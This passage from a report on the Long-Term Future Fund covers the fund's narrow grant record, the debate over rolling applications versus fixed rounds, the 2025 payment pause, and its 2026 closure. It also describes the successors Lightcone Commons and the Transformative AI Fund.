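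### A broad scope and a narrow set of grants

The fund's description of its scope could also mislead people. On its website, the fund listed AI as its main focus but welcomed applications on other global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or nuclear conflict. One applicant had proposed projects outside AI and biosecurity, and knew several others who had done the same. Among recent grants, the applicant found many for AI, some for biosecurity and community infrastructure, and none for other catastrophic risks. The applicant asked the fund for an example of a project on those other risks that it would support, or a plain statement that it did not plan to support any.

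Parikh confirmed that the fund rarely made grants outside AI and biosecurity, and that even biosecurity grants had become relatively rare. The fund occasionally supported forecasting, broad research on long-term strategy, and efforts to build up the field. He expected this to continue. The applicant replied that the website should say so, because otherwise people would write applications, and managers would read them, for nothing. Parikh didn't want to rule out areas where the fund still made a few grants, but offered to check whether the applications it received differed much from those it funded. The applicant then named climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, and supervolcanoes as the areas at issue.

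Donors had made much the same complaint in 2020. At the time, the first sentence of the fund's page gave AI and pandemics equal prominence, and the statement that grants had so far prioritised AI came about 1,500 words later. One reader calculated from the grants that AI had received about 19 times as much money as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Vollmer answered that few people sought grants for pandemic work, and that giving it less prominence might reduce applications further.

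This and Parikh's are both sensible reasons to keep inviting applications, but a fund could still publish the number of grants in each area beside the invitation. The numbers would have mattered most to applicants who were rejected without reasons, since they could not tell whether the managers doubted them, the project or the whole field. Managers' preferences also differed. In the 2023 session, Daniel Eth said that the fund had historically made too many biology-related grants and that he tended to score such applications lower than his colleagues did.

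JJ Hepburn, who had applied to both the LTFF and SFF, described another difficulty with rolling applications. A rejected applicant may see that the fund supported a similar or apparently weaker project a year earlier, and find it hard to appreciate that the bar might have been different then. The LTFF's bar did rise sharply in 2022 and 2023. Funders that work in rounds change their standards too, and SFF supported Hepburn in one round and not in a later one. In the later round, however, he could see that the new projects SFF had chosen were clearly awesome, and accept that there was no money left for him.

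## Fixed rounds, the 2025 pause and the closure in 2026

Hepburn's larger argument for rounds, beyond the fairer comparison they gave rejected applicants, was that certainty matters more than speed. In *Uncommon career advice*, he argued that someone who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 days and gets it in 85. He had run AI Safety Support, which had received money from both the LTFF and SFF, and he closed it partly because he did not want to be an applicant again. He had lost a lot of sleep waiting, and had worried about seeming pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job.

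### Hepburn's proposal and the defence of rolling applications

If Hepburn ran an AI safety fund, it would start taking applications and donations on the same day and stop taking both 90 days later. The managers would then have a fixed budget and would only have to rank a fixed pool of applications against each other. They would have no reason to reject a decent project in case a better one arrived the next week, or to delay an acceptance in the hope of more donations, as the LTFF had done in September 2023. The fund would set a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable", and would try to reduce lateness before trying to shorten the total wait. Afterwards it would publish how much money applicants had requested and received, so that they could see when a shortage of funds had reduced their chances.

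He thought deadlines were good for applicants too, because some people procrastinate and never apply. He had probably applied to SFF more often than to the LTFF, mostly because SFF had a deadline.

An LTFF manager replied that a fair share of the fund's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Some applications also took far longer to evaluate than others. A single decision date makes people with easy applications wait needlessly, and forces a fund to reject some promising ones because it can't finish investigating them in time.

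The point about difficult applications seems weaker, since a fund could carry them over to the next round and tell the applicants. Urgent requests are a real problem for fixed rounds. Hepburn agreed that he had sometimes valued a quick answer, but he thought separate funders should handle urgent cases, long investigations and everything else. The LTFF was trying to do all three through one form, so it could not give anyone a specific estimate. He also believed it was crowding out new funders who might have done better.

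After Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was closing, several people told him about their own experiences. Some had received funding more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they did not reapply, and a few had left the field. Statistics on response times would not show these decisions to stop applying, but Hepburn acknowledged that people with bad experiences were more likely to contact him.

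### Lightspeed Grants, 2023

Habryka had already tried a faster kind of round in June 2023, when his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened Lightspeed Grants for the kinds of projects that the LTFF and SFF supported. Its largest funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Habryka wrote that existing grantmakers could take months to respond, often without updates, and that donors made this worse by each waiting to see whether another would pay first.

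Lightspeed's application took one to two hours to complete, and the round closed after 30 days, on 6 July. Applicants would hear by around the start of August, a wait of about 60 days for those who applied on the first day and about 30 for those who applied on the last. Anyone who needed an answer sooner could ask for a "venture grant", which a separate group of evaluators could make before the round finished. They would respond within 14 days. This combination of a fixed date for most people and a fast track for urgent cases came close to meeting the LTFF manager's objection.

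Hepburn and Habryka disagreed about how well Lightspeed had kept to schedule. Hepburn remembered decisions taking much longer than expected, though still being pretty quick. He thought the name had been a mistake because it raised expectations. He also thought the S-Process, which Lightspeed used to combine its evaluators' rankings, was an odd choice for a fast programme because one missing input could delay everything. Habryka answered that Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and had announced the main decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later. More money had then arrived, and Lightspeed had reversed some rejections.

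Both accounts could be right, since those later grants would have made the round look unfinished. Neither man gave dates, and Habryka was defending his own programme. Hepburn still praised Lightspeed's communication with applicants, which he considered much better than the LTFF's handling of its slow decisions that year. If he remembered the delay correctly, his reaction supports his view that people will tolerate some lateness when a funder keeps them informed.

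Lightspeed started with $5 million and distributed about $10 million. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and Habryka estimated that running the round took another eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. The LTFF had about 1.5 full-time equivalents, or 18 months of work a year, for grants worth about $9 million. The comparison is biased in Lightspeed's favor, because the eight months exclude the evaluators' hours and Lightspeed may have made fewer, larger grants. Still, running a round did not obviously take more work than running the LTFF.

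Paying for the work was harder. Habryka said funders were reluctant to support coordination, and that giving away millions of dollars did not go well with being sued by FTX. He would need about $500,000 a year to run more rounds, and Lightspeed did not become a regular programme.

### The LTFF's round of early 2025

The LTFF returned to rounds at the start of 2025, as a trial. It set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. It hoped that a round would give applicants predictable dates, show donors more clearly what their money achieved, and let managers reset the funding bar. The fund believed there were now many more good projects, but less money for them and more restrictions on how it could be spent.

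Someone who applied on the last day would wait up to 44 days. That is about two weeks longer than the earlier median of 29 days that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported, but the applicant would know the date in advance. By Hepburn's standard this was an improvement, if the fund kept to that date.

The fund did not fully follow his proposal. It announced no fixed budget, and it kept accepting urgent applications rather than leaving them to other funders, through a fast track with a substantially higher bar. Applicants in a hurry therefore faced worse odds, which may have discouraged people from exaggerating their urgency but also penalised those who could not wait. The form also stayed open all year, and the fund would hold late applications for the next round, which it expected a few months later.

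The change was least helpful to people who had already applied. The fund aimed to contact them all before 1 February and to fund the most important projects quickly. But it expected to move most of the other promising projects into the round, so someone who had applied in November could wait until the end of March.

At launch, the link to the application form led to an error page. After the fund fixed it, another reader reported the same error and asked whether there was a different way to apply for the fast track. According to the form, the fund could not make grants running beyond 31 August 2025, a serious limit for anyone planning a year's work. When two people asked what this meant for them, the fund replied that it had just managed to lift the restriction, but the old date stayed on the form for some time.

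It is unclear whether the fund met its dates in March and April. In their notes on funders, Austin and others at Manifund describe the switch to rounds as recent and give a typical wait of two to six weeks, but they follow that figure with a question mark, so it is too tentative to settle this. There is also no clear sign of a second round, or of when the fund returned to rolling decisions. By that spring, EA Funds was again inviting people to apply at any time and to name the date by which they needed an answer.

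### The pause of June and July 2025

EA Funds then had to stop paying new grants for two months. CEA and Effective Ventures would not process its new recommendations between 1 June and 31 July, for operational reasons connected with their separation (EA Funds, 2025). EA Funds was merging into CEA at the same time.

The cut-off for applicants came earlier, on 9 May. EA Funds would not process anything submitted after that date until at least 1 August, so a person who applied on 10 May would wait at least 83 days before the legal checks could begin. EA Funds also warned that it probably wouldn't evaluate every earlier application by 1 June, and would give priority to promising or urgent ones. Successful applicants had until 10 June to complete their paperwork if they wanted the money before August.

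Some readers took "processing" to include evaluation. A staff member explained that managers would keep reading applications throughout the pause and that only the legal checks and payments would stop. She could not say how likely an EAIF applicant was to hear back by mid-August. Another person, who had received a recommendation on 31 May and sent in the documents on 2 June, asked whether the money would come before or after the pause.

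The pause therefore may not have lengthened the LTFF's response times, which are counted only up to the decision. An applicant could hear in June that managers had recommended the grant but still be unable to rely on it, because every recommendation depended on the legal checks.

Individuals faced further delay when payments resumed. In an undated notice, EA Funds said the LTFF and EAIF were prioritising charities registered in the United States or Britain, for operational reasons following the pause. Everyone else could still apply but should "allow extra time". This affected the LTFF more than most funds because so many of its grants went to individuals. The same page still described grants as "usually granted within 21 days", well over a year after EA Funds staff had acknowledged that the figure was there.

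### Parikh's reasons for closing

Parikh, who by then led the LTFF, announced in August 2026 that he and the other managers were stepping back. He said that the reasons he gave were his own and that his colleagues might disagree with some of them.

One reason was that the managers had better uses for their time. Parikh thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice neglected considerations and act on them. He did not think a shortage of hours for evaluating applications was the main obstacle to spending the billions of dollars that AI company employees were expected to donate. Several managers had found work that fitted well with grantmaking but seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

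The LTFF also mattered less than it once had. In the closure announcement, Parikh recalled that few others were funding AI safety when the fund began in 2017. Since then, other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building. This does not fit well with Hepburn's fear that the LTFF was crowding out newcomers, although the newcomers may have left funding gaps of their own. EA Funds still thought few large funders would consider a first grant of $25,000.

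His third reason was the legal friction over unusual grants. Some of these grants also risked harming the reputation of CEA and of effective altruism generally. Parikh considered CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to make that trade-off himself. He added that CEA was working on better processes for such grants.

Parikh did not list slow decisions among his reasons for the closure, and he touched on them only indirectly, in his remarks about legally awkward grants and dedicated staff. Watine had discussed the long waits more directly. The closure does not show whether the LTFF had failed its applicants.

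Parikh decided against handing the fund to new managers because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned.

### What happened to people who were still waiting

The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds. Most of the $2.8 million would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which listed a contribution of about $2 million from the LTFF. If those figures are right, around $800,000 remained for the fund's ordinary process.

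Applicants with open applications did not have to do anything. The managers were still considering these applications for the remaining money and promised an answer either way, though they gave no date. If an applicant had ticked the box allowing the LTFF to share the application with other funders, Lightcone Commons would normally have received a copy and emailed the applicant about how to edit it. The managers might also pass the application to the successor fund, even after rejecting it themselves, and would tell the applicant if they did. Without permission to share it, only the LTFF would consider the application.

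Habryka was now both an LTFF manager and the head of the platform that would distribute much of its money. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader approved but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

### Lightcone Commons and the S-Process

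Lightcone Commons expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round, including up to $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Like Lightspeed, it used the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which used the same process in its own rounds, explained that the S stands for "simulation" because participants can simulate what would happen if funders delegated their money differently.

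Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they should receive money, and says how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of the money. Funders rank evaluators, or projects directly, in the same way. When two funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total giving. For example, one funder might be giving away $3 million and want a project to get $100,000, while another is giving away $1 million and wants it to get $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

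Unlike LTFF applicants, who needed an average score above a bar, applicants here needed a high ranking from one evaluator with enough money to allocate, and nobody could veto the grant. That should help projects on which evaluators strongly disagree. But evaluators did not have to consider every application. Lightcone staff read each one first and gave it one to five stars, and a reader asked whether these ratings would end up determining where the money went.

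Rejected applicants might not learn more than they had from the LTFF. Evaluators were encouraged to write documents explaining their rankings, but even the most open setting let everyone on the platform except applicants read them.

Unlike Lightspeed, the platform also had a way to pay for its work. Funders paid a fee of 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. On a round of $15 million to $25 million, Lightcone's share would be $450,000 to $750,000 before any discounts for large funders, about as much as Habryka had said he needed for a whole year.

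Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Lightcone Commons promised recommendations by 23 October. Successful applicants could expect the money about a month later. Someone who had applied to the LTFF on 1 June would have waited almost five months for that October decision.

A reader complained that with rounds every three months and a two-month evaluation, people would wait two to five months, longer than at other major funders. Habryka replied that this was a misunderstanding, because only the first round needed a fixed pool and later waits would average about two months. He said some people would hear much sooner, because funders could give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. He hoped to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, cutting the average wait to two or three weeks, and said he would be surprised if the platform did not become the fastest of its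 size by a wide margin. The system had not yet completed a round, and the LTFF had also begun its rolling applications with a target of three weeks.

By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and published a report on what it had funded. The decisions were therefore at most about three weeks late, and may have been on time. The announcement alone does not show how many of the grants went to people who had first applied to the LTFF. For new applicants, Lightcone Commons' *Apply* gives no response date and says only that evaluators will consider proposals once the round begins.

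### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which opened on the day the LTFF announced its closure. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, ran it full-time. EA Funds was also hiring a full-time officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and someone to run operations across all its funds. Parikh stayed on as an adviser. EA Funds modelled TAIF on its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it attributed mainly to a full-time head and the team she had hired.

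As with the LTFF, anyone could apply to TAIF at any time, usually for less than $150,000. TAIF's scope was narrower than the LTFF's, and EA Funds stated it more explicitly. TAIF would support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where these overlapped with AI, which should save some people from writing applications that had little chance of success.

EA Funds chose rolling applications because opportunities "rarely arrive on a given schedule", and because people who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. The choice is consistent with Bergal's 2023 advice to return to rounds only if the LTFF could not hire full-time staff. EA Funds was in effect assuming that staffing had caused the LTFF's delays, and that rolling applications would work with people available every day.

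It named quick and reliable answers as one of its top priorities but declined to publish a target until it could "stand behind" the number. It warned that waits would be longer in the first few months. This caution is sensible given the LTFF's experience, but it left the first applicants without a date to plan around. An estimate of three or four months would have been more useful.

EA Funds also promised quarterly reports with figures on response times, breakdowns of the grants and explanations of a representative selection. Grants that needed privacy would still count in the totals. The reports would restore some of the public reasoning that the LTFF had given up under Bergal. EA Funds asked readers to judge TAIF by these reports rather than by its launch announcement, and promised the first one before the end of 2026, which was still a few weeks away in early December.
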